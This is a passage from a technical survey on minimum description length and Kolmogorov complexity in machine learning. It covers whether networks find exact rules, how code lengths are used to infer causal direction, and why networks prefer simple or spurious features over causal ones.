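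The network can count exactly only if its gates are fully open, which takes large weights. The hand-built network uses weights of 127. A gate with an input of 5 lets through 99.3% of the stored count at each step, so only about half is left after 100 steps. The usual penalties on weights discourage the exact solution, because L1 penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and L2 the sum of their squares. With the weakest L2 penalty tested, the hand-built network's loss was about 37,000, compared with 42 for the best trained network.

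Lan and colleagues then measured description length instead. They wrote each weight as a fraction and encoded its sign, numerator and denominator, which gives round numbers short codes whatever their size. Under this code, the three weights compare as follows.

| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 = 1117/50,000 | 0.02234 | 0.0005 | 57 |

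Under the MDL objective, the hand-built network scored about 3,900 and the trained one 5,900. Both predicted the training data almost equally well, so the difference comes mainly from the length of the encoded weights. Some of it arises because nothing in gradient descent makes the weights settle on round numbers.

Lan and colleagues also changed the perfect network's weights in random directions and found that the original always had the better MDL score. This is weak evidence, because random changes turn any round weights into long fractions. A wrong network with round weights would probably pass the same test.

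In a stronger test, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*) put a perfect recurrent network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic search. The search could change both weights and connections, so it could reach other networks with round weights. They repeated this for six artificial languages, using different objectives. The table shows how far the selected network's test loss was above the best possible loss.

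| Language | Perfect network, bits | MDL network, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| one kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
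| toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL kept the perfect network for the first three languages, but for the language with two kinds of bracket it chose a network that was 252 bits shorter and fitted the training data slightly worse, by about 9 on the same scale. If that gap grew in proportion to the data, MDL would choose the perfect network given about 30 times as much data. MDL therefore favours an exact rule only when there are enough data for the rule's better fit to outweigh its extra length. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, MDL selected a network for this language that matched the perfect one's test loss.

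The choice of primitives mattered here too. When there were two kinds of bracket, the networks were allowed to use units that multiply and units that compute the remainder after dividing by three, because the perfect network needed them.

### A description length without a slope

Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from perfect weights in three of the languages. In the language with one kind of bracket, the loss rose from 0.8% above the best possible to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. With no penalty, it rose by at most 0.2 points in any of the three languages. They could not include MDL because its objective gives gradient descent no useful slope. The weight 0.1 takes 13 bits to encode and 0.1001 takes 51, and some fractions between them take even more. The bit count jumps up and down like this at every scale, so the effect of a small change in a weight is no guide to which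 direction will lower the count.

A genetic search doesn't need a gradient, but it takes far more computation. Each of Abudy and colleagues' genetic runs used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas the gradient descent experiments finished within an hour on a personal computer. Genetic searches can find exact networks as well as keep them. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues trained small networks under MDL on several such languages and on addition, and proved some of them correct for inputs of any length.

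L1 and L2 penalties also don't count information stored in the digits of a small weight, a possibility Musat ruled out by fixing the precision. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find such a weight, so in practice the penalty on large, round weights seems to be the more important problem.

A smoother objective solves only part of the problem. Shaw and colleagues designed one for transformers, but standard optimisers still failed to find good solutions with it.

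### Networks that guide a search

A network can help a search even if it only approximates the rule. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, trains a network on the data and then tests the network for symmetries. If a force depends only on the difference between two positions, moving both by the same amount should leave the network's prediction almost unchanged. AI Feynman can then replace the two positions with their difference and search for a shorter formula. It recovered all 100 formulas in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while an earlier program recovered 71. The method helps most when the law has symmetries and is smooth enough for a network to approximate.

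DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, trains a network to predict which operations a task needs, so that the search can try likely programs first. It also turns fragments that recur in its solutions into new primitives. Suppose a program has ten nodes and the language has 30 symbols, which gives about 6 × 10^14 ways to fill the nodes. If one new primitive replaces five of the nodes, the program shrinks to six nodes, with about 9 × 10^8 ways to fill them. The new primitive helps if later tasks resemble earlier ones. Programs that don't use it become slightly harder to find, because there are more symbols to try at every node.

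Other systems train a transformer on many random formulas and their values, so that it can propose a formula for new data without a long search. But the prior is then fixed, and Cranmer notes that such a model depends on the limited range of formulas in its training data.

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this approach to a minimal but universal programming language. They generated sequences by running random programs and trained networks to predict the next symbol. The best possible predictor for such data weights each program by its probability, as the universal prior does, so the preference for short programs comes from the data and not from gradient descent. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned transferred to other kinds of sequence. But a particular 30-bit program comes up only about once in a billion samples, so the network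 has to generalise from shorter or similar programs, and how it does this depends on its own inductive bias.

### Language models that write formulas and code

Language models bring a much larger store of earlier solutions to the search. In a typical system, the model proposes a formula with blanks for the constants, an ordinary optimiser fills in the blanks, and the model receives the best attempts before it proposes more. Its training text makes it more likely to propose familiar scientific formulas, so it may need far fewer attempts than a random search. In effect, the system measures a formula's length in a language that contains much of published science.

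This makes it hard to tell discovery from recall. A model that recognises six planets may write down Kepler's law from memory. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench in 2025 to prevent such recall, with 239 problems that rewrite known laws in unusual forms or add invented terms. The best system they tested recovered 31.5% of the formulas. Those systems used language models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

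The KoLMogorov Test, which Ori Yoran and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires a model to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence, and the length of that program is the sequence's K. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both released in 2024, did poorly. Smaller models trained for the task compressed artificial sequences better than earlier methods, but this skill transferred badly to real text, sound and DNA. Unlike the artificial sequences, which come from short programs in a known language, real recordings contain noise that no program can compress.

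### Learning a program from its steps

Gradient descent can find exact programs if the training data include enough of the intermediate steps. In an example from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), a small recurrent network moves around a grid of symbols. At each step it reads a cell, writes a symbol and moves on. The grid serves as unlimited memory, so the network only has to learn a finite table of what to do next. It is trained on what an expert program reads, writes and does at each step, but not on the expert's internal state.

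With 25 such records of binary addition, on numbers of at most three digits, the network learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Another network, with 4,335 weights, learned to run other programs from 75 records. It worked on five programs that had not occurred in training, with inputs 100 times as long. Papazov and colleagues then extracted a discrete table from trained networks and proved that it carries out the intended algorithm for inputs of any length. (Their proofs for the networks themselves need further assumptions, which they support with experiments.)

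An exhaustive search could identify the same program from such records, but its running time would grow exponentially with the number of internal states. Gradient descent avoids that exponential growth here because the records break a long computation into single steps. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner can't identify every computable function from inputs and final outputs alone, however many examples it receives. In principle, it can do so from records of the steps, even if the expert's internal state remains hidden.

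## Does the causal direction stay the shorter one when Kolmogorov complexity is replaced by something computable?

Often the only data are two columns of numbers, such as the altitudes and temperatures of cities, with no record of the steps that link cause and effect. If K were computable, Janzing and Schölkopf's claim that the causal factorisation is the shorter one would be enough to find the direction. In practice, people compare computable code lengths, and whether the causal direction is still the shorter one depends on the code.

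### A tie between two strings

Janzing and Schölkopf begin with individual objects, each written as a string. Under their algorithmic Markov condition, once we have the shortest description of an object's direct causes, nothing else except the object's own effects tells us more about it. Suppose someone copies a text with mistakes, and someone else copies the copy. Given the first copy, the original doesn't help to describe the second. They prove that, up to a constant, the condition is equivalent to

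K(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_j K(x_j | shortest description of the direct causes of x_j).

They also prove that the condition holds whenever a short program computes each object from its direct causes and some independent noise.

Identical strings don't always need a causal explanation. If two people write down the same 1,000 random binary digits, there must be a common source. But if both write down the first 1,000 binary digits of π, they may have had the same idea independently, because a short program can generate those digits, so they contain little information to share.

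For two objects, the condition allows either direction. Let x be the list of observed causes, y the list of effects, and x* and y* their shortest programs. Up to a constant,

K(x) + K(y | x*) = K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y*).

This equation is called symmetry of information. It means that x contains as much information about y as y does about x, so both orders have the same length.

The postulate of algorithmic independence of conditionals breaks the tie. It concerns the distributions that produced the data, not the data themselves. A causal hypothesis is acceptable only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the mechanisms. For one cause C and one effect E, this means that, up to a constant,

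K(P_CE) = K(P_C) + K(P_E|C).

We can also compute the joint distribution from P_E and P_C|E by multiplying them. So K(P_CE) is at most K(P_E) + K(P_C|E), up to a constant, and therefore

K(P_C) + K(P_E|C) ≤ K(P_E) + K(P_C|E).

If neither order gives a description as short as K(P_CE), Janzing and Schölkopf reject both causal directions and suspect another explanation, such as a hidden common cause. In one of their examples, a hidden list of n random settings determines the distributions of two variables that don't affect each other. Describing the variables in either order means describing the settings twice, which takes 2n bits, while a description that includes the hidden list takes n bits.

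In some cases even K can't identify the direction. Suppose a process follows the same mechanism at every step and has run until its distribution no longer changes. If only one distribution is stable under the mechanism, the mechanism determines that distribution, and together they determine the backward conditional. The backward description is then at most a constant longer than the forward one.

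### Eight values and one error rate

A small example shows how much depends on the code. Suppose C has eight possible values with arbitrary probabilities. Specifying P_C takes seven numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. E copies C with error rate ε, and the other seven values are equally likely when an error occurs, so P_E|C takes only one number, ε. At 10 bits per number, the causal order takes 70 bits for P_C and 10 for P_E|C, or 80 in total.

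In the reverse order, P_E also takes seven numbers, or 70 bits. P_C|E depends on ε and on the seven numbers that specify P_C. For example, if ε is 7% and the probabilities of C are 50, 20, 10, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1%, C matches E 99% of the time when E has its most common value, but only 48% of the time when E has its rarest. P_C|E therefore takes another 80 bits, for a total of 150. Of these, 70 are redundant, because P_C can be worked out from P_E and ε.

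The table compares this code with three others for the same joint distribution.

| Code | C first, bits | E first, bits |
|---|---|---|
| separate descriptions, free numbers only | 80 | 150 |
| the second description may reuse numbers from the first | 80 | 80 |
| every conditional as a full table | 630 | 630 |
| a single error rate if one fits, otherwise a full table | about 80 | about 630 |

A full table has seven numbers for each of the eight values of the known variable. The known variable's own distribution needs seven more, so either order takes 63 numbers and the asymmetry disappears. The last code exaggerates the asymmetry. P_C|E has no single error rate, so this code has to use the full table, which makes the reverse order almost eight times as long as the causal one. With K, the reverse order can be at most about twice as long.

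### When data stand in for distributions

In practice we have only a sample from the distributions. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) describes two concessions people make when they replace K with MDL. They have to choose a class of models in advance, and they measure the description length of the data rather than of the distribution.

Including the data could bring back the tie, because K of the data is symmetric. Marx and Vreeken show that the asymmetry survives if the code describes the distributions separately from the data. They add up four lengths:

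K(P_C) + K(c | P_C) + K(P_E|C) + K(e | c, P_E|C),

where c and e are the observed cause and effect. On average, the second and fourth terms add up to the entropy of the joint distribution, up to a constant. This is the average number of bits that the best code needs for an outcome when the distribution is known. It is the same in both orders, so the difference between the totals is again the difference between the descriptions of the distributions. In the example with eight values, 1,000 pairs take about 2,730 bits in either order. The totals are then about 2,810 bits for the causal order and 2,880 for the reverse.

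Marx and Vreeken warn against codes that use the data on one variable to shorten the description of the conditional distribution. A long list of effects reveals P_E, so a code that reads this list before it describes P_C|E doesn't have to repeat the 70 shared bits, and the two orders are equally long again.

Their theorem assumes that the code uses the true distributions. Janzing and Schölkopf had pointed out that when P_C and P_E|C are estimated from a finite sample, both estimates depend on how often each value of C occurred, so they can share information even if the true distributions don't. They suggest estimating the mechanism from a subsample that no longer reflects these frequencies, for example one with the same number of cases for every value of C. If the estimated mechanism still shares much information with P_C, we can reject the hypothesis that C causes E.

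### Tables of counts

Two-part MDL also depends on how many bits we allow for each number in the model. Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, avoid this choice by using a single code for a whole class of models. For data x, its length is

S(x) = −log₂ P(x | best model for x) + log₂ R.

To get R, we take every possible dataset of the same size, find the probability its best-fitting model gives it, and add up these probabilities. A class that can fit almost any dataset has a large R. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess length over the best model in the class. Stochastic complexity, like K, doesn't depend on how we write down the parameters. It is also computable, which K is not, but it misses every regularity that the class can't express.

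Their method, CISC, encodes the effects separately for each value of the cause, so it again uses a full table. Such a table fits the data equally well in both orders, so only the terms with R can differ. In the example with eight values, the causal order is about 6 bits shorter for large samples, compared with 70 bits under the code that counts only free numbers.

Those 6 bits come from log₂ R, not from the numbers that P_E and P_C|E share. Each further observation in a row of the table adds less to log₂ R than the one before, so the code is shorter when a few rows contain most of the data. If both variables have the same number of values, CISC therefore tends to choose the one with the less even distribution as the cause. Copying errors make a distribution more even, so CISC gets this example right.

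CISC can also get the direction wrong. Suppose all eight values of C are equally likely, and E copies C except when a fault resets it to 1, which happens in 60% of cases. The description in the causal order has only one free parameter. But E is less evenly distributed than C, and for large samples the CISC code is about 24 bits shorter in the wrong direction, from E to C.

Budhathoki and Vreeken tested CISC on 95 of the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of pairs of real-world variables whose causal direction people consider known. It was right on about 67% of them. It was right on all 21 pairs where its two code lengths differed most, and on 80% of the pairs in the top 45% by that difference. Coin flips would usually get between 40% and 60% of the 95 pairs right, so CISC did better than chance.

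However, they treated all the data as discrete, although many of the variables are continuous. Rounding therefore affects the code length by changing the number of distinct values. Several pairs also come from the same source, so the benchmark amounts to fewer than 95 independent tests. Like most of these methods, CISC assumes there is no hidden common cause.

### Curves and word counts

For continuous variables, a code can describe a curve instead of a table. Regression-based methods fit E as a function of C, count the bits needed to describe the curve and the deviations from it, and then repeat this with E and C swapped. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) describe several of these methods in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*. For example, SLOPE combines functions from a fixed list, and QCCD fits curves to several quantiles of the effect.

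Such codes can detect a simple mechanism that a full table would hide, but only if their family of curves can describe it simply. For example, the volume of air in a round balloon determines its radius, which grows as the cube root of the volume. A method that fits only polynomials needs many terms to approximate the cube root but only one to give volume as a function of radius, so it may select the radius as the cause. With K, the difference between the two directions is at most a small constant, because the programs for cubes and cube roots are about equally short.

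A richer class of functions doesn't necessarily solve this. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) applies MDL to dense classes, which can approximate any function in some broad range as closely as we like. But polynomials are already dense among the continuous functions on an interval, and density only guarantees that the class contains a close fit, which may still need a long description.

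The Markov condition itself does not require K. In 2010, Bastian Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf extended it to any submodular measure of information, meaning that adding an object to a collection never increases the measure by more than adding it to part of that collection would. The number of distinct words in a set of texts is one such measure. If a second text draws on a first and a third draws only on the second, any word that the third shares with the first should also occur in the second, apart from coincidences. Compressed file size, for example with a Lempel-Ziv method, can also serve as an approximate measure of information here.

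Symmetry of information still holds for these measures. The amount that two texts share, R(x) + R(y) − R(x, y), where R is the chosen measure, doesn't depend on which text comes first. So R can't be used to determine the causal direction from two texts alone. The measure also has to suit the mechanism. A translation depends entirely on the original, but the two may have hardly a word in common, so a measure based on shared words would fail to detect the dependence.

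### A time limit on programs

Another substitute keeps the general-purpose programming language but limits the running time. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because Vitányi's search through all programs can stop each one after t steps. However, symmetry of information fails for K^t if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Most of cryptography depends on such functions.

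Suppose f is a one-way permutation of the n-bit strings. Let C be n random bits and E = f(C). Describing C and then E takes about n bits plus a constant for the program that computes f. Describing E first also takes about n bits, because E is random too, but we then need a program that recovers C from E within the time limit.

This program can't be very short. If 2·log₂ n bits were usually enough, anyone could invert f by trying all n² programs of that length (a million for n = 1,000) and checking each answer with f. The same argument works for any fixed multiple of log₂ n, so for long strings the reverse order is longer by more than any such multiple. Without a time limit, a short program can search through all 2^n inputs, so the two orders are about equally long.

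A time limit can therefore reveal a causal direction even for a single pair of strings, especially when the mechanism is quick to simulate forwards and slow to invert. Janzing and Schölkopf mention a model in which P_E|C is efficient to compute while P_C|E is NP-hard. But many mechanisms are easy to compute in both directions. The theory also becomes harder, because the close match between algorithmic and statistical information holds only without resource limits.

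*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with proving that the symmetry fails if one-way functions exist. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves a near converse for programs that can use random numbers. If no one-way functions exist, the symmetry holds for most pairs from any efficient random source, at infinitely many string lengths.

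*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure of symmetry under polynomial time limits as well supported but unproven. Researchers have proved that symmetry fails for Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The paper also proves that symmetry holds on average for programs that can use random numbers and can also guess a string and check it. One-way functions don't cause the same problem there, because a program can guess the input and check it with f.

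That search takes exponential time, and a much faster method may not exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a small share of strings. So the assumption that creates the asymmetry, that one-way functions exist, also rules out measuring it efficiently in every case.

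### Codes from trained networks

A trained network can also supply the code. The description length then depends on which functions the network can represent with few bits.

Tran and colleagues do this in a method called COMIC. Training finds a bell curve for each weight instead of a single value. The code length is the average number of bits needed to encode the effects given the causes, plus a term that measures how much the weights' bell curves differ from a prior chosen in advance. If the prior is centred at 0 with width 1 and a weight's trained bell curve is centred at 0.5, the weight takes 2.8 bits when its curve has width 0.1 and 9.4 bits when the width is 0.001. As with the rounded threshold function, a network has a short description if it works with imprecise weights.

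COMIC computes this length in both directions and chooses the shorter one as causal. The COMIC paper reports better results than earlier methods on most of its synthetic and real benchmarks, and proves that enough data identify the direction under its modelling assumptions. The causal direction can therefore stay the shorter one when the code is based on a neural network. But COMIC trains its networks to minimise the code length, which ordinary gradient descent doesn't do, so ordinary training may find networks for which the comparison gives a different result.

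A prequential code encodes each item with a network trained on the items before it, and it does not require bell curves. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that the extra bits this code uses while the network is still learning are an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The paper measures that length relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce, so the code reflects the algorithm's inductive bias.

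*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a doctoral thesis, compares code lengths for translated texts, where the original causes the translation. The code was shorter in the causal direction on five of six datasets. On the English-to-Spanish dataset, one of the largest, the difference was 346 kilobits. The datasets cover each pair of languages in both directions, so a method that always named the same language as the cause would get only three right. But random guessing would get five or more right about 11% of the time, and the thesis leaves statistical significance as an open problem.

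Training speed might also reveal the causal direction. Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and takes the direction that trains faster as the causal one. Tamim argues that if Y = f(X) + noise, the forward network's errors approach noise that is independent of its input, while the reverse network's errors remain related to its input. Tamim reports getting 26 out of 30 correct on synthetic data and 96% on the Tübingen pairs.

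These results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the experiment may not isolate learning speed. Each network trains until its error on held-out data falls below a fixed threshold. Tamim's theory implies that the reverse network has a higher minimum error, so it may never reach the threshold however fast it learns. The method could therefore be comparing how much noise remains in each direction. The method also fails when the mechanism is linear with Gaussian noise, or when different causes can produce the same effect, as in one step of the logistic map.

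The method's answers also depend on the units. When the two variables were not rescaled to the same spread, it was right only 6 times out of 30. A change of units adds only a few bits to K, but here it reversed most of the answers.

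## When a causal and a spurious feature compete, which does a network choose?

In Waterbirds, a benchmark dataset of bird pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are shown against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can tell the two groups apart by the bird or by the background. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but fails on pictures such as a duck in a field. The bird's own features are causal and predict the label everywhere. Janzing and Schölkopf's claim that the causal factorisation is the shorter one doesn't settle which feature the network will use, because it compares two ways to describe the same variables, not two features that predict the same label.

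### Ignoring all but the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. They gave networks inputs with 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One coordinate needed a single threshold to separate the classes, while the other 49 needed four each because the classes alternated in five slabs.

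Several kinds of network relied only on the single-threshold coordinate. Shuffling its values among the test examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 coordinates made no difference. But when the single-threshold coordinate was missing from the training data, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was uninformative in 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while the other coordinates had seven slabs and still predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on this dataset reached about 95% accuracy and did not use the seven-slab coordinates.

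An ordinary code would favour the slabs after fairly few examples. With a one-threshold rule, each uninformative example takes one extra bit to encode, which averages 0.1 bits per example across the training set. A seven-slab rule has six thresholds, which adds 80 bits at 16 bits per threshold, so it gives a shorter total code once there are more than 800 examples. The training sets were almost certainly larger than that, since they were large enough for the networks to learn the slabs on their own.

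### Predictive or merely available

How easily a network learns a feature depends on more than the number of thresholds. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, the share of training examples where it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each was a clue to the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was the better clue. Description length doesn't explain this, since a program that reads the square's colour is equally long whether the square is large or small.

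For wide two-layer ReLU networks, an approximate rule can be derived from the neural tangent kernel. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance from the boundary to each class's average, in units of the spread within the class. A feature with 90% accuracy has μ = 1.28, and one with 85% accuracy has μ = 1.04, so the network relies more on the less accurate feature once its scale is about 24% larger than the other's. The experiments used much larger differences in scale, such as a factor of 64. For linear networks, the theory predicts no such bias, and the experiments showed little.

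A feature can also win because most examples have it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that form clusters. Suppose the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and the variance within clusters is σ². If a share π of the examples belongs to a cluster, the trained network gives that cluster's direction a weight of size

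π/(σ² + π).

With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.001, both weights are close to 1. In their theory, Hermann and colleagues assume very little scatter within classes, which may be why they find no bias in linear networks.

The sum σ² + π is also the eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns each direction. So the network learns the common feature first and still relies on it more after training. Earlier work attributed this preference to the bias towards wide margins, but Lim and colleagues show that it can remain when the training method penalises large margins.

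### Paying for accuracy with data

Two-part MDL also favours common features, because a rule that covers more examples saves more bits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this principle to predict at what amount of data a network changes from one feature to another. They treat a trained network as the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p).

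Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits the model needs per label compared with one that knows the true probabilities. For each model, the total is a straight line in N that starts at L(p) and has slope D(p).

Take a spurious model of 200 bits with 0.30 excess bits per example, and a causal model of 2,000 bits with 0.05 (the numbers are invented). The causal model costs 1,800 bits more but saves 0.25 bits per example, so the lines cross at

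N = 1,800/0.25 = 7,200.

With fewer examples the spurious model gives the shorter total, and with more the causal one does.

More data can also count against the causal model. Training data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a spurious feature may point to different labels in each. A model that can identify the environment from small details in the input can use the spurious feature correctly in all of them. It may then predict the training data better than the causal model does, but it can fail in a new environment. If such a model takes 12,000 bits and has no excess, it overtakes the causal model at N = 10,000/0.05 = 200,000.

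| Training examples | Spurious model, total bits | Causal model, total bits | Environment model, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 12,000 |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 12,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,200 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 12,000 |

The causal model is the best choice only between 7,200 and 200,000 examples. If the environment model took fewer than 2,360 bits, it would overtake the spurious model before the causal model could, so the causal model would never be the best choice.

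### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which the network has to classify as below 5 or at least 5. The digit's shape is the causal feature and its colour is the spurious one. In one environment low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.

To set a spurious feature (colour) against a causal one (shape), the experiment used 75% of its images from one environment and 25% from the other. Colour alone then gives the right answer for 75% of the images, and shape gives it for all of them.

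To set the causal feature against an environment cue, they used the two environments equally often, so that colour alone does not predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape predicts the label with at most 85% accuracy, and chose the colours based on the labels after flipping. They then replaced the last column of pixels with a watermark, one of 50 random patterns specific to the environment. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label every time.

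They measured L(p) with a prequential code, which encodes each label using a network trained on the earlier labels. The sender and receiver both have the images and start with the same untrained network, so the receiver can repeat the training on the labels received so far, and the sender never has to transmit the weights. Early labels take more bits than later ones, and the sum of these extra bits is the estimate of L(p).

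For example, suppose each label takes 1 bit for the first 1,000 examples, 0.4 bits for the next 1,000 and 0.1 bits from then on. The model's description length is then 1,000 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.3 = 1,200 bits. By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples. To measure the complexity of one feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. Retraining after every example would take too long, so they retrained only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

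They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on unshuffled datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The dataset sizes at which reliance switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. When the colour cue was noisier, networks stopped relying on it at smaller dataset sizes, and when there were more watermark patterns, they kept relying on shape up to larger ones. With watermarks present, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then fell, as the theory predicts.

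The theory matched the networks less closely near the crossover. It predicts that the learner switches from one feature to the other at a single size, but the networks switched gradually and used some of both in between. The theory also considers only models that use separate features, whereas in most real tasks several features each help a little.

### Whose description length?

Marty and colleagues start from K, the length of the shortest possible description of a model, but they measure description length by training networks. They acknowledge that the measured length depends on the prior knowledge built into the learning algorithm. Their result therefore shows that the features networks learn track this measured length, not that they track K. The two lengths can differ, as they do for the parity of 30 bits. K is about 80 bits, but an ordinary network stays at chance, so its prequential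 code continues to use one bit for every label.

They measured each feature's prequential code length separately, then predicted what networks would do with all the features at once, so the result isn't circular. It might also explain Shah and colleagues' findings. Suppose a network needs n examples to learn the seven-slab rule on its own and does no better than chance until then. The rule's prequential code length is then about n bits. Since the rule saves only 0.1 bits per example compared with the simple feature, the network should switch to it at roughly 10n examples. A training set just large enough to learn the slabs alone would be about ten times too small for the network to switch.

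The watermark experiment suggests that the networks' lengths differ from K. Listing the 100 patterns takes 3,200 bits, but a rule that only has to be right on those patterns can be much shorter. A random yes-or-no function assigns all 100 to the right environment with probability 2^(−100), so we can specify the first function that works by its position in a fixed pseudorandom list, which takes about 100 bits plus the fixed instructions for generating the list. A program that recognises handwriting probably takes more than that total. An ideal learner with the universal prior would then prefer the watermark, which is also more accurate, and there would be no window for the causal feature. The networks had such a window because they learn shapes from fewer examples than they need to memorise random patterns.

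A clearer test would set a causal rule with a short program and high sensitivity against a spurious cue that is smooth but needs a long program. The input would be 100 bits, written as ±1, and the label would be the product of three of them, `x[3]*x[41]*x[77]`, which takes 128 bits to write. The other 97 bits would be chosen so that a threshold function of them, with random weights, agrees with the label 90% of the time. Even with only four bits per weight, that function takes 388 bits.

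The product has a shorter program than the smooth cue and is more accurate, so an ideal learner should settle on it within a few hundred examples. For a network, learning a parity of k bits among n takes an estimated n^(k−1) examples. It therefore needs about 10,000 examples to find the product, which puts the product's description length for the network near 10,000 bits. The smooth cue leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, so the network should switch from it to the product at around 21,000 examples. If the network never switched, however large the training set, its preference for the smooth cue would be stronger than either kind of description length implies.

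Paren ran a related experiment in which every feature was a parity. Five weak parities each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and one strong parity agreed with it every time. With 8,000 examples, both an MLP and a transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they had trouble using the strong parity once it was computed from ten or more bits and each weak parity from at least four.

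Program length would favour the strong feature here. If each weak parity uses three of the 40 bits and the strong one uses five, specifying the five weak subsets takes about 66 bits and specifying the strong one takes 19. The strong feature also saves nearly 7,000 bits on the labels. A network's own description length can account for the failure, because a parity of five bits among 40 takes many examples to find. But no smooth cue competed with the parities, so the experiment doesn't show what a network does when one is available.

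As in Paren's experiments with single parities, more data did not always help. With new examples at every step, the MLP used the strong feature more successfully, but the transformer often did worse. With only two competing parities and at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the better one. The transformer also trained for longer on larger datasets. A theory that predicts the switch from the amount of data alone would leave out the effect of training time.

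### Relearning after a change

A learner that relies on the wrong feature has to relearn when the world changes. In 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Tristan Deleu and colleagues proposed that a model with the right causal structure relearns faster. In their example, it rains more often in some months, but people are just as likely to carry umbrellas when it rains. A model that stores the probability of rain separately from how people respond to it only has to update the probability of rain.

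*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a cause and an effect that each had ten possible values. The causal model stored the distribution of the cause and a table of the effect given the cause. The reverse model did the same with the two variables swapped, so both fitted the original data equally well. When the cause's distribution changed, the causal model had to relearn 9 numbers and the reverse model all 99. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster, and the difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. Bengio and colleagues suggested using this difference to discover which variable is the cause.

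In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out that the number of parameters doesn't by itself determine how fast gradient descent adapts. The known limits on its speed depend on the squared distance between the old weights and the best new ones. They proved that if the cause's distribution changes, this squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model, where K is the number of categories.

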